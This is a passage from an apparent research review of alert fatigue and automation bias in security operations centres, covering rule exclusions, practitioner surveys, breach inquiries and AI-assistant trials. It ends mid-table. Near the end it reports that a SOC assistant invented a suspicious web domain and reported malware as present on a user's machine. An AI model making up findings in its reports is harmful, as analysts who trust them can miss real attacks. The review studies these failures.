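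Use was also very uneven. One analyst sent about 600 of the queries, and 34 of the 45 analysts used the tool only lightly. The order of the most common tasks stayed the same when the researchers left out the heaviest users. A few light users seem to have quit after bad experiences, one of them after two wrong answers in a row, but others carried on despite errors. The people who kept using the tool may therefore have been the ones who trusted it more or had learned which questions it answered well.

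These findings can't be applied to products that put a verdict at the top of the screen, because analysts who rarely ask for verdicts may still be swayed by the ones they get. At eSentire, analysts had to decide that they needed help and then write a question, so they had usually looked at some of the evidence already. With an automatic verdict, they see the conclusion first. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict missed far more attacks than those who saw no verdict, although the order of the emails may explain part of the difference.

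CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* describes a follow-up planned by the Australian research agency, using two years of data on the analysts' use of ChatGPT. The follow-up may show whether analysts ask for more verdicts as they get used to the tool, but not how they treat verdicts they didn't request. Researchers need to observe tools that give a verdict every time to learn that. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* comes closer to this, reporting on the year-long deployment of an AI companion in a university centre. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps in a Security Operations Center* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, 2026) describes an assistant that also gives a verdict in every report, but the researchers tested it only on themselves, with eight tickets.

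### How silencing an alarm creates a blind spot

The quickest way to quiet a noisy rule is to add an exception, or exclusion. Suppose the clerk's company keeps getting password-spraying alerts from its foreign branch, all caused by phones with old passwords. An engineer excludes the branch's network address, and the alerts stop. A year later, an intruder gets into the branch's network and starts guessing passwords from there, which the rule would have caught if it didn't now ignore that address. The engineer's decision was reasonable when the phones were the only cause, and nothing has happened since to make anyone reconsider it.

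*The Exclusion Ratchet* measures how often engineers remove exclusions from detection rules after adding them. It covers nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules that many organisations copy into their own systems. Over 8,234 revisions, contributors added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended with more exclusions and 37 with fewer. An estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force after three years.

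One rule raises an alert when a program loads a component of the Windows system for making backup copies, which ransomware often tampers with before encrypting files. Ordinary backup software loads the same component, so contributors have added 27 exclusions to the rule over the years. Of those, 24 remain, and somebody rewrote the other three in a slightly different form. One exclusion covers everything in the "Program Files" folder, where most Windows software is installed. According to a comment beside it, users should replace the folder with the specific programs they need. The exclusion has not changed in three and a half years, and anyone who copies the rule without reading the comment will get no alert from it when a program in that folder loads the component.

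The paper's explanation is that people review a rule when it fires, and a mistaken exclusion blocks the alerts that would reveal the mistake. The rule still fires on other activity, so it seems to be working. About three-quarters of the withdrawals came within a year and almost none after two years, which fits this explanation. But the timing would also fit if contributors corrected the bad exclusions early and the ones that lasted were sound.

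Contributors did not seem to take more care where an exclusion could do more damage. Of the 71 exclusions to rules that were the only ones in the collection covering an attack technique, 63 (89%) were still in force at the end of the study, compared with 86% where other rules covered the same technique. With only 71 exclusions in the first group, the study could have missed a modest difference.

A long-lasting exclusion is not necessarily harmful. If the backup program is still in use, the exclusion should stay, and the revision history doesn't record when an engineer reviews an exclusion and decides to keep it. SigmaHQ is a shared library, not a working SOC, so the data contain no attacks that an exclusion hid. The paper calculates that an attacker without special privileges could meet 64% of the exclusions based on file locations by choosing a suitable file name. That figure is probably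 too high because the calculation treats each condition separately. In the backup rule, for example, many of the exclusions also require the program to be in the Windows folder, where an ordinary user can't normally put files.

The paper suggests giving each exclusion a review date, starting with the 12% of file-based exclusions that are both broad and easy for an attacker to meet. Engineers can review exclusions because each one is a line of text that they can find and delete. An AI filter that learns from analysts' past closures may also come to ignore the branch office, but engineers would have no such line to review.

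## What analysts and managers report in interviews and surveys

SigmaHQ's revision history shows when engineers silenced an alarm, but not what they were thinking or whether they worried about it later. Researchers can ask about both in interviews and surveys, which also reach many more centres than an observer could visit. But people can report only what they have noticed and are willing to admit.

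### How much false alarms bother people

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven centres, five of them in Britain. The figure in the title comes from a lead analyst at a British security firm, who estimated that 99% of its alarms were false positives but said that analysts still had to look at them. One survey respondent estimated that 1 in every 100 alerts they investigated was a real threat, and another estimated 50 in 200.

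Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of these alarms are harmless triggers rather than mistakes by the tools. For example, one centre received many alerts about outdated versions of Java, a widely used programming platform. The alerts were accurate, but many companies knowingly run old versions because other software depends on them. The evidence that most alarms are of this kind is thin. It comes mainly from the experience of one incident responder at a different centre, and the analyst who gave the 99% figure did not separate harmless triggers from tool mistakes. However, a later count by Yang and colleagues is consistent with the conclusion.

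The line between a harmless trigger and a tool's mistake isn't always clear. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", which is also the command for deleting a table from a database. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The rule matched the text it was written to detect, so this could count as a harmless trigger, but an engineer could just as well call the rule faulty.

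Harmless activity often triggers alerts, partly because the people who write the rules don't know each customer's circumstances. The analysts may not know them either. One team investigated a surge of unusual network traffic and found that it came from a new security tool nobody had told them about.

Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed eight analysts and ten managers for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* and concluded that false positives were not a major problem. They write in the introduction that none of the 18 considered them one, but in the results section they report that 15 did not. Their table also shows that 12.5% of analysts and 20% of managers, or one analyst and two managers, did see a problem. Many more, 71% of the analysts who discussed the subject and 60% of the managers, complained that they didn't know which devices were on their networks.

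These findings conflict less than they seem to. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 of 20 people agreed that tools frequently produced false positives, but false positives can be frequent without being a major problem. The complaint about unknown devices may also partly be a complaint about false positives, because an analyst who doesn't know what a machine is for can't tell a nightly backup from data theft.

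Kokulu and colleagues' interviewees also said they adjusted their rules whenever false positives appeared. One manager could have eliminated every false positive, but only by missing some real attacks. Staff at a centre that has silenced its noisiest rules will have few false positives to complain about, even if the centre now misses real attacks.

Some of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees said that analysts at centres that monitor other companies' systems tend to pass doubtful alerts on to the customer because they fear looking incompetent or incurring fines. These analysts may be just as tired of false alarms as anyone else, but dismissing an alert is riskier for them than forwarding it.

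### Where the alert counts come from

Articles about alert fatigue often say that a SOC receives 960, 3,000 or 3,832 alerts a day. All three figures come from surveys by companies that sell products for dealing with alerts.

The figure of 3,832 alerts and the claim that teams ignore 62% of alerts both come from Vectra AI's *2024 State of Threat Detection* (2024), which is based on a survey of 2,000 security professionals. Vectra AI commissioned the survey, and the research firm Sapio carried it out in June 2024. Techzine reports lower alert volumes from Vectra AI's next survey, of 1,450 people.

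The other two figures come from Prophet Security, which sells an AI platform for SOCs. *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* (Kohgadai, 2025) gives an average of 960 for all organisations and 3,181 for those with at least 20,000 employees. *Security Teams are Drowning in Alerts, Turning to AI* (Smith, 2025) gives the sample size as 282 people. Prophet repeated the survey a year later, and the results are in *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) and *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (Expert Insights). *AI Overload* (BriefGlance, 2026) summarises a survey that a third vendor, Crogl, commissioned from the Ponemon Institute.

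| Survey | Respondents | Alerts a day | Alerts not handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectra AI, 2024 | 2,000 | 3,832 | 62% "ignored" |
| Vectra AI, 2025 | 1,450 | 2,992 | 63% "unaddressed" |
| Prophet Security, 2025 | 282 | 960 (3,181 in the largest organisations) | 40% not investigated |
| Prophet Security, 2026 | 250 | Mean near 1,000, median about 100 | 28% not investigated |
| Crogl, 2026 | 649 | More than 4,000 | 63% not investigated |

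Prophet's first survey reported an average of 960 alerts a day, but a few very busy centres can raise an average far above the typical load. If nine centres receive 100 alerts a day and a tenth receives 9,100, the mean is 1,000. In Prophet's second survey, in 2026, half the organisations received about 100 alerts or fewer, and only 27% received 500 or more. An article that gives 960 as the typical load is therefore describing an unusually busy centre.

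The number of alerts is also a poor guide to workload. At five minutes each, 100 alerts would take one analyst just over an eight-hour shift. Prophet's respondents put the average investigation at 75 minutes, and at that rate the same alerts would take almost 16 shifts.

People may also count different things. Even on its quietest days, the centre that Yang and colleagues studied logged several times as many alerts as the average in any of these surveys. If a tool combines 50 raw alerts into one incident, a manager can truthfully report 50 or one.

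"Ignored" is even less clear. It suggests a choice, but Vectra AI's *2023 State of Threat Detection* (2023) referred to alerts that teams couldn't deal with, which suggests a lack of time. An alert may go unopened because a filter closed it, because an analyst had already opened another alert from the same incident, because the shift ended, or because analysts no longer trust the rule that triggered it. Only the last is clearly alert fatigue. The Identity Theft Resource Center, a US non-profit, leaves out this uncertainty when it repeats that 62% of alerts "are ignored".

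In Prophet's 2026 survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert nobody had investigated later turned into a serious incident. This doesn't show that the typical uninvestigated alert is dangerous. If a centre receives 100 alerts a day and leaves 28 of them uninvestigated, that adds up to about 10,000 a year, so one such incident in a year would mean that about one uninvestigated alert in 10,000 became serious. The centre would still want to prevent it. A more telling result is that two in five respondents had disabled a detection rule, or considered it, because they couldn't keep up with its alerts.

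People sometimes cite the annual SOC survey run by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, for daily alert counts and the share of alerts left uninvestigated. Crowley (2025), in *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, gives neither figure. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, a SANS paper sponsored by the vendor TandemTrace, credits that survey with the finding that two-thirds of teams can't keep pace with their alerts, and SANS's summary of the paper credits it with the finding that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. Neither finding is in Crowley's report. Fuchs also writes that "enterprises" face upwards of 3,000 alerts a day, but Prophet found that figure only in very large ones. The key findings that SANS (2026) published from its next survey, which had 444 respondents, don't include an alert count either.

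Anton Chuvakin, a security specialist, collected many such statistics in *Anton's Alert Fatigue* (Security Boulevard, 2024) and called much of the data "befuddling, conflicting and useless". That is a fair description of the daily counts, but the surveys consistently show that many teams leave a substantial share of their alerts uninvestigated. They cannot show how much of this is due to fatigue.

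### What practitioners fear about language models

Only two of the 20 people in Alahmadi and colleagues' survey used tools based on machine learning, so their answers provide almost no evidence about automation bias. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) addressed it directly in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Between January 2025 and April 2026, they interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. Seven were analysts, nine were security engineers, six were managers or heads of security, and three were red teamers, who test defences by attacking them. Much of what the study reports about analysts therefore comes from their colleagues and managers.

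The interviews lasted 79 minutes on average. Participants listed possible uses for language models, drew an ideal workflow and then argued against their own design. The interviewer then presented five risks: fabricated output, bias, declining performance over time, leaks of confidential data and over-reliance. In almost all the interviews, participants gave over-reliance the highest rating, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks.

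The ranking depends partly on how the researchers set up the question. They defined over-reliance as "excessive dependence" that may reduce necessary oversight, so it was bad by definition. They also left attacks on the model itself off the list, though many participants raised these anyway, were very worried about them, and might have rated them just as highly. The risks also overlap, since a fabricated finding does much more harm if somebody believes it.

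Most participants blamed over-reliance on people more than on the technology. Thurner and colleagues grouped the causes they named into seven human factors.

| Factor | How it leads people to accept wrong output |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Analysts who know little about a subject trust the model more than senior colleagues do |
| Familiarisation | After using the tool constantly, people become less able to check a case themselves |
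| Normalisation | As trust grows, accepting output unchecked slowly becomes normal |
| Time pressure | Accepting the output is a shortcut when there is too much to do |
| Burnout and fatigue | Exhausted people have less energy for critical thinking |
| Presentation bias | A wrong explanation can still be coherent and convincing |
| Identification | People feel less responsible for a decision they share with an AI |

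The interviews could not test these theories about causes. Earlier experiments support some of them, such as competing demands on attention and a weaker sense of responsibility. But Parasuraman and Manzey found that experts also show automation bias, so a senior analyst's review may offer less protection than participants assumed.

Time pressure and fatigue matter most for the link between alert fatigue and automation bias. If they do make people accept a model's output, a large number of false alarms could cause both problems. Participants found this plausible, but nobody in the study measured whether the same analysts accepted more wrong answers on busier days.

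Thurner and colleagues recorded which claims came from experience and which were predictions. Several of the reported problems had already happened. A few participants admitted they didn't always check a model's output. One manager's model kept flagging nightly backups as possible data theft because it had no information about the company's routines. At another organisation, employees forwarded data to their private email accounts so they could put it into ChatGPT.

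The most vivid account of over-reliance came from a SOC manager in the United States, who was predicting what might happen rather than describing what had happened at the centre. In this account, people use a language model in daily life, find that it works and start to trust it. They then use it at work, where it also does well, and one day they skip the review because that is easier. They keep skipping it until the model is making more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing. Participants' fears that analysts would lose their skills were also predictions, and the paper describes no attack that a centre missed because somebody trusted a language model.

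The manager's account may still be right. If reviews did disappear in this way, the people involved would struggle to report it because they wouldn't notice it happening. Interviews are more likely to reveal the early stage, when someone still remembers skipping a check and feels uneasy about it.

Most participants thought that language models should err on the side of raising false alarms and leave the final check to people. Models would then wrongly dismiss fewer attacks, but analysts would receive more false alarms, and participants said that tired and hurried analysts are the most likely to stop checking.

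### Distrusting a tool and relying on it anyway

In surveys, security staff often sound too sceptical of AI to be at much risk of automation bias. Boughton and Reid (2025) surveyed 58 security professionals, recruited mainly through LinkedIn, for *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations*. Only 11 (19%) had a high degree of trust in AI recommendations, yet 84% said AI succeeded in filtering out or reducing irrelevant alerts. Boughton and Reid give this second figure as a share of all participants, although only 68% worked for organisations that used AI for security. Some of the 84% may therefore have been judging tools their own organisation didn't have.

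People can hold both views because they don't think of filtering as a recommendation. One respondent trusted AI "for correlation, not for action". Another said that it removed the non-issues before the team logged in. But removing an alert from the queue is an action, and a team that never sees the removed alerts is relying completely on the AI's judgement that they were harmless. In Meyer's terms, these respondents report low compliance and may have very high reliance. Wrong "harmless" verdicts also misled analysts the most in Microsoft's phishing trial, so a question about trust in recommendations can fail to measure the kind of trust that does the most damage.

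People can also be sceptical of a tool in general and still follow it on a particular alert. Skitka's students underrated their aid but followed most of its wrong instructions. Malamas and Koutras say that analysts adjust their reliance from moment to moment, depending on how urgent the task is, how serious a mistake would be and how well the tool has performed before. An analyst may sincerely tell an interviewer that AI output always needs checking, then accept a verdict without checking it near the end of a shift.

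People also keep using tools they don't much like. In Crowley's survey, generative language tools scored 2 out of 4 for satisfaction, near the bottom of the list, but 40% of respondents said their centre used AI or machine learning outside any defined workflow. In the 2026 SANS survey, 79% of centres used such tools and 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. Without a defined workflow, it may be nobody's job to check the output.

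Answers also depend on the respondent's role. Digiworld's *Exabeam research uncovers AI disconnect between security leaders and practitioners* (2025) reports that in a survey of 1,000 professionals by the security vendor Exabeam, 71% of executives but only 22% of analysts believed AI had significantly improved productivity. Executives may see savings across the whole team that an individual analyst doesn't, or they may not see the time analysts spend correcting the tool.

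Percentages from small interview studies need care. In Kokulu and colleagues' study, 78% of managers and 33% of analysts considered their centre's automation insufficient. Not everyone discussed the subject, so the percentages probably represent seven of nine managers and two of six analysts. A gap that large between such small groups could easily arise by chance.

A percentage for automation bias would be even harder to interpret. Suppose 9 of 20 interviewees describe accepting an AI's verdict without checking it, and a researcher reports that 45% show automation bias. The 45% is the share of people who noticed the habit and mentioned it. It does not measure how often they accept wrong verdicts, and they may have had good reason to accept some verdicts unchecked. Someone who never checks and has stopped thinking about it would be counted as unbiased. A training course on automation bias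 could reduce the bias and still raise the figure, because more people would recognise the habit in themselves.

Self-reports are more reliable about things that people can observe. When Alahmadi and colleagues asked whether tools frequently produced false positives, 14 people agreed and two disagreed. Asked whether tools frequently missed attacks, five agreed, six disagreed and nine were neutral. Analysts seldom learn of missed attacks, and they are just as unlikely to notice that they wrongly trusted a "harmless" verdict. Moosmann and colleagues found that analysts often couldn't give a valid reason even for their correct decisions, so their explanations of mistakes are unlikely to be more reliable.

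Interviews and surveys can show that practitioners worry about over-reliance, that some knowingly skip checks, and that the conditions they blame for over-reliance are common. For instance, 57% of Boughton and Reid's respondents had no formal training in AI. But interviews and surveys can't show how often analysts wrongly defer to a tool. Asking about specific behaviour would help more than asking about trust. A researcher who asks an analyst how many of last week's AI-closed alerts they reopened can check the answer against the SOC's records.

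## What inquiries into missed alerts found

Inquiries into serious breaches can compare what staff remember with emails and logs. Three breaches are publicly documented in detail. They hit the US retailer Target in 2013, Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) in 2021 and the phone software company 3CX in 2023. In each one, security tools detected the attack days before the worst of the damage. 3CX is the only case in which someone involved said that earlier false alarms had influenced the decision on how to respond, and that person ran a software company, not a SOC. Commentators nonetheless often attribute such failures to alert fatigue.

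### Target

The attackers got into Target's network with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They put one kind of malware on the tills to copy card numbers and another on Target's servers to send the numbers out. The main official account is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which committee staff compiled from press reports and outside analyses before Target had finished its own forensic examination.

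Around 28 November, Target's Symantec antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on a server. On 30 November, the attackers installed malware to send data out of the network, and FireEye, a malware detection tool, raised urgent alerts about the same server. It raised more when the attackers updated the malware around midnight on 2 December. Card data began leaving the network that day and kept leaving for about two weeks. Target learned of the breach from the Department of Justice on 12 December.

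The Senate staff could not establish whether anyone had examined the alerts. Target told reporters in March 2014 that its team had evaluated some of the attackers' activity and decided that no immediate follow-up was needed. If that evaluation covered the FireEye alerts, analysts examined and dismissed them, but Target did not explain why in its statement.

The Senate staff suggested that analysts might have taken the alert for a false positive "if the system was frequently alarming". They gave no figures for how often it did, so alert fatigue is only a guess. Other explanations are just as plausible. The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", which didn't indicate what the malware did, and the team may have had no clear procedure for following it up. Target had also not allowed FireEye to delete malware automatically. It may have distrusted the tool, or simply been cautious because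 the software could delete a legitimate program by mistake.

If Target had responded promptly to the first FireEye alerts, it would have had about two days to stop the card data from leaving. But deleting the malware on the server would not have removed it from the tills, so the attackers could have tried again unless the investigation had gone further. The thieves also took personal details of up to 70 million customers. Public reports don't clearly explain how they reached those records, so whether acting on the alerts could have protected the records is uncertain.

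### Ireland's Health Service Executive

The HSE provides Ireland's public health services and has more than 70,000 computers and other devices. Early on 14 May 2021, criminals encrypted much of its network with Conti ransomware, and recovery took more than four months. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review for the HSE's board, traces the attack to a malicious spreadsheet. An employee opened it on 18 March, and several warnings followed.

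| Date | Alert or warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Antivirus detects two tools popular with ransomware groups on the first infected computer | No investigation; the software was set to record threats, not block them |
| 7 May | Antivirus detects one of these tools, Cobalt Strike, on six servers | None until 12 May |
| 10 May | A hospital asks its security supplier whether Cobalt Strike alerts are a concern | Supplier says the risk is low because the antivirus has dealt with the threat |
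| 12 May | The HSE's own supplier reports alerts on two servers | HSE runs the scans the supplier asked for |
| 12 May, evening | A second hospital warns that it is under attack, apparently from the HSE's network | HSE investigates the next day and concludes that the hospital is the source |
| 13 May | The HSE's supplier reports unhandled threats on at least 16 systems | Security team asks for servers to be restarted |

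Nobody at the HSE seems to have examined the alerts of 31 March and 7 May when they came in. The HSE had no effective security monitoring, and nobody watched the antivirus system around the clock. About 15 people worked in security roles, two of them students, and no single manager was responsible for security. These are failures of staffing and responsibility rather than examples of alert fatigue, which affects people who are reading alerts.

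The HSE did examine the later warnings but misjudged them. According to PwC, the HSE responded poorly to the antivirus alerts because it lacked procedures for handling incidents and the expertise to see what Cobalt Strike meant. The HSE had a contract for emergency help with critical incidents but did not use it. It also failed to connect its supplier's emails with the second hospital's warning, although together they pointed to the HSE's own servers.

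The first hospital's case comes closest to automation bias. Its supplier reassured the hospital because the antivirus software had supposedly dealt with the threat, but according to PwC the software had failed to quarantine the malicious files on two systems. One alert concerned a domain controller, a server that manages accounts across a network, so somebody should have asked how an attacker's tool had got there even if the software had removed it. PwC doesn't describe what the supplier looked at. The supplier may have trusted a misleading status message or assumed that the software had worked. The hospital itself was deferring to a human expert rather than to software.

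The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) identifies the second hospital as Beaumont Hospital. Beaumont called in incident responders, reset 4,500 passwords and changed its firewall settings, and the attackers never managed to run the ransomware there. Ireland's Department of Health reacted to an alert on 13 May by installing detection software on most of its systems, which blocked nearly all of the attack. PwC concludes that a similar response by the HSE would probably have prevented the widespread encryption.

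This comparison is better evidence than most judgements made after a breach, because all three organisations faced the same attackers in the same week. But Beaumont already had suitable security tools, and the HSE had a much larger and more complex network to protect. The HSE had less than two days left when its supplier wrote on 12 May, but would have had a week if it had acted on the alerts of 7 May.

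The ransomware also encrypted the server that collected the antivirus alerts. The HSE therefore could not determine which detections had reached its central console, let alone whether false alarms had made them hard to notice.

### 3CX

In March 2023, hackers linked to North Korea hid malicious code in 3CX's desktop phone app, which customers received as an official update. Security products began flagging the app on 22 March, and SentinelOne's software quarantined the installers by default.

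*3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action* (Goodin, 2023) quotes a discussion on 3CX's forum in which customers asked about the warnings. The customers soon decided that SentinelOne was wrong and created exceptions so that the app could run. On 28 March one of them wrote that they had done the same but disliked "defaulting to trust". A 3CX support worker then told customers to contact SentinelOne. When one customer suggested that 3CX should do so itself, the worker replied that it was "not exactly our place to comment on it". The next day CrowdStrike (2023) reported that the app was contacting servers controlled by attackers, and that in a few cases the attackers were typing commands on infected machines.

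3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, explained the delay in CyberScoop's *'They outsmarted us.' 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*. He said security products flagged the company's app quite often, so "we didn't take it that seriously". 3CX uploaded the app to VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus engines, and none found anything wrong. Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) adds that a second check a few days later gave the same result.

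3CX examined the warning and dismissed it, partly because of earlier false alarms. One of the security vendor Fortinet's own alerts fires on both the clean app and the compromised one, which gives some support to Galea's account. 3CX's distrust of a noisy alarm is part of what people mean by alert fatigue, but nothing suggests that anyone there was worn out by alerts.

Galea also rejected SentinelOne's warning because VirusTotal gave the all-clear, so the case combines distrust of alarms with reliance on a machine. SentinelOne had reacted to what the app did, such as injecting code into another program, whereas VirusTotal mainly tests whether antivirus engines recognise a file. Those engines were unlikely to recognise new malware inside an officially signed app, so the clean result was weak evidence that the app was safe.

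Unclear responsibility made the problem worse. Customers wanted an answer from 3CX, but its support staff referred them to SentinelOne. 3CX later promised a formal plan for handling alerts and 24-hour monitoring. Its forum now has a *Security / Anti Virus Alerts* section, where staff promise to forward customers' reports to the relevant security firm.

An earlier warning from 3CX could have prevented many of the thefts. According to Fortinet, the malware waited seven days after installation before downloading its final component, which stole information. A customer who installed the update on 22 March therefore had until 29 March to remove it. The exceptions did more harm than ignoring the alerts would have, because they let an app run that the security software had already stopped.

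Later accounts of the incident differ from the forum discussion. 3CX's *Security incident update* begins with a third party's report on 29 March and leaves out the week of customer complaints. ReversingLabs, which now supplies security tools to 3CX, writes that 3CX told users to exempt the app from scanning, but in the posts Goodin quotes, customers came up with the exceptions themselves.

### Why no public case involves an AI verdict

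As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of analysts dismissing a real attack because an AI tool had ranked it low or called it harmless. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack*, which is marketing material, describes the opposite case, in which people distrusted an AI that was right. The company says its AI blocked the compromised app days before the public warnings, its own researchers took almost a day to work out why, and some customers overrode the block.

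The lack of public cases is weak evidence that AI verdicts rarely mislead analysts. Centres seldom learn that a closed alert was real, and even then an investigator would need to know what verdict and score the analyst saw. Scores can change as new alerts arrive, and the vendor may have replaced the model since. A log entry that reads "false positive" may not show whether the analyst checked the evidence or just agreed with the tool. If the tool closed the alert, the case would look like an ordinary missed detection. The attackers may also have destroyed records, as they did at the HSE. A company that expects lawsuits has little reason to publish the records that remain.

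Even with complete records, an investigator looking at one missed attack cannot tell whether a wrong "harmless" verdict caused the analyst to miss it. Judging by the control group in Microsoft's phishing trial, more than a third of the analysts who missed an attack after seeing such a verdict would have missed it anyway. Researchers can estimate the verdict's effect by comparing groups, but an incident report covers only missed attacks and has no comparison group.

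### What incident reports leave out

Inquiries rarely look at the similar alerts that staff were right to close. Suppose security products had wrongly flagged 3CX's app 200 times before March 2023. Dismissing the warnings would have been right 200 times out of 201, and an inquiry would study the one exception. Galea said only that earlier warnings were frequent. To judge whether 3CX was careless, we would need to know how many there were, whether they looked like the genuine one, and how much work a proper check would have taken.

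Many customers reported this warning at once, and TechTarget notes that products from Sophos and ESET flagged the app too. But a sudden burst of warnings about a well-known product could still be a false alarm. In the same week, Microsoft Defender wrongly flagged many links to the video-call service Zoom. Outsiders often offer alert fatigue as an explanation for missed alerts, as Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Technology Institute did when he suggested that the Zoom alerts might have led security teams to ignore valid warnings. That is plausible, but Ullrich named no team that had done so.

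Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The Senate Commerce Committee's staff thought an upload from Target to a server in Russia would presumably have seemed suspicious if anyone had noticed it. But the attackers sent data out only between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., probably to hide it among the day's normal traffic, and some accounts also mention servers in Miami. Even afterwards, a director at the security firm McAfee called the malware "absolutely unsophisticated", while a Department of Homeland Security official called it "incredibly sophisticated".

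The Senate staff used a "kill chain", which divides an attack into seven steps, from gathering information to stealing data. The defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. A successful attack has passed all seven, so investigators using this method can always name several points at which the victim might have stopped it. Listing these points is useful for planning defences, but it doesn't show that the victim was more careless than companies that escaped attack.

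Inquiries could test for fatigue more directly by sampling other alerts that the same analysts closed in the weeks before the breach. Fatigue would be a reasonable explanation if the analysts checked those alerts less and less thoroughly as false alarms piled up, but the procedure would be the more likely cause if they had always checked such alerts just as briefly.

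## Tests of raw evidence and explanations

During the attack on Ireland's health service, a security supplier reassured a hospital that antivirus software had dealt with the threat, but malicious files remained on two systems. A list of those files would have shown that the supplier was wrong. Researchers have tested whether people catch more of an AI tool's wrong conclusions when it shows such evidence beside its verdict, and whether an explanation of the verdict works as well.

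### Four ways to support one verdict

Suppose an AI tool labels the clerk's 03:12 login harmless on the assumption that the clerk is visiting the foreign branch. The clerk is actually asleep at home, and an attacker inside the branch's network has logged in with the clerk's password. The tool could support its verdict in four ways.

| Kind of support | What the analyst sees | Can it reveal the error? |
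|---|---|---|
| Raw evidence | Log lines: login at 03:12 from the branch's address on an unknown device; the clerk's phone collecting email over home broadband at 03:05; a new mailbox rule at 03:20 | Yes, if the analyst reads them |
| Written rationale | "Staff often visit this branch, and the password was correct. This fits business travel." | Only if the analyst already doubts the trip |
| Influential features | Company address: strongly towards harmless. Correct password: towards harmless. Thirty failed logins: towards malicious | Indirectly, since nothing about the clerk's whereabouts is on the list |
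| Counterfactual | "If the address did not belong to the branch, the verdict would be malicious." | Indirectly, since the analyst learns that the verdict depends on the address |

Raw evidence, such as log lines, lookup results and screenshots of those results, exists independently of the AI's reasoning. The other three kinds describe how the AI reached its verdict, though the description may not be accurate. Every statement in the rationale above is true, but the verdict is wrong. The counterfactual at least identifies a fact worth checking, but someone still has to check it.

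Raw evidence can mislead too, because the tool selects which records to fetch. If it had fetched only the 03:12 login, the analyst would have seen a genuine log line that is consistent with the travel explanation.

### Screenshots in a working centre

The 14-month university study in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* tested raw evidence on live alerts. Two doctoral researchers worked as Tier 1 analysts and built an assistant that followed the centre's manual routine. It checked the reputation of outside addresses, searched the SIEM for the machine involved, identified the owner and drafted the closing report. The assistant was available to experienced analysts for the last four months, and six of them used it on 108 tickets, the centre's records of alerts to be closed.

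At first the drafts gave lookup results as text. The text was correct, but analysts were reluctant to use it, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. The researchers then added screenshots of the source pages. The model could produce only text, so analysts knew it had not made up the images.

The researchers compared the wording of each draft with the wording of the report the analyst filed. A score of 100% means the analyst kept essentially all of the draft. A report written from scratch still scores about 50%, because it mentions the same addresses and machines.

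| | Before screenshots | After screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 3 | 105 |
| Median reuse | 50.0% | 96.7% |
| Mean reuse | 66.0% | 86.1% |
| Tickets with at least 95% reuse | 1 | 58 |

The median before the change is the score of a single ticket, so this comparison is very weak evidence. The growth in use is better evidence. Analysts used the assistant on about 1% of the centre's tickets in its first four weeks and 48% in the last four. But they were also getting used to the tool and customising its instructions. Median reuse was 98% for drafts made under an analyst's own instructions, compared with 70% under the original ones. Screenshots probably helped, but the study can't separate their effect from these other changes.

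Analysts used at least some of the draft's text on 98 of the 108 tickets (91%). They could have done so because they had checked the draft, because they trusted it, or because they wanted to avoid typing. Analysts at this centre always attached screenshots to their reports, so a ready-made screenshot saved them work whether or not they studied it.

The analysts' changes show that they read the assistant's conclusions. They kept its verdict on 72 tickets (67%) and its recommendation on 74 (69%). They deleted the recommended action on the other 34, usually keeping most of the investigation. One analyst asked where a suspicious web domain had come from and discovered that the assistant had invented it.

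However, 34 of the 36 verdicts that analysts changed moved towards "harmless". The published counts also imply that analysts accepted all 38 of the assistant's "harmless" verdicts. All 38 may have been right, since real attacks are rare, but nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets. The study therefore shows that analysts resisted unnecessary alarm, but not whether they would have caught an attack the assistant missed. Analysts sent the assistant a follow-up message on only 17 tickets, though they could have checked the screenshots without sending one.

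A screenshot proves only that a lookup returned a certain result, not that the lookup was relevant. One alert linked to a page about a known piece of malware as background on the detection rule. The assistant looked the malware up and reported it as if it were on the user's machine. The analyst closed the ticket as harmless. An authentic screenshot of that page would have made the assistant's mistake look better supported.

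Fifteen of the alerts that the assistant called uncertain and analysts called harmless involved a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts judged these harmless because they knew that students there often ran such services, a fact that was not on the screen. In five other cases, the analyst and the assistant had the same evidence but disagreed about how much an address's clean reputation should count against a rule that had flagged its traffic.

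Researchers would need to plant errors, as Bono did in the phishing trial, to tell whether analysts verify the draft or defer to it. They could attach a genuine screenshot that contradicts the draft and count how many analysts notice.

### A trial of four displays

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) directly compared types of explanation. Rajhans, who works at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, recruited 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each participant judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each of four displays. The combined display showed a confidence bar and a written rationale that participants could open.

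| Display | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload rating (out of 100) | "Trust calibration" (out of 100) | Decisions changed after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
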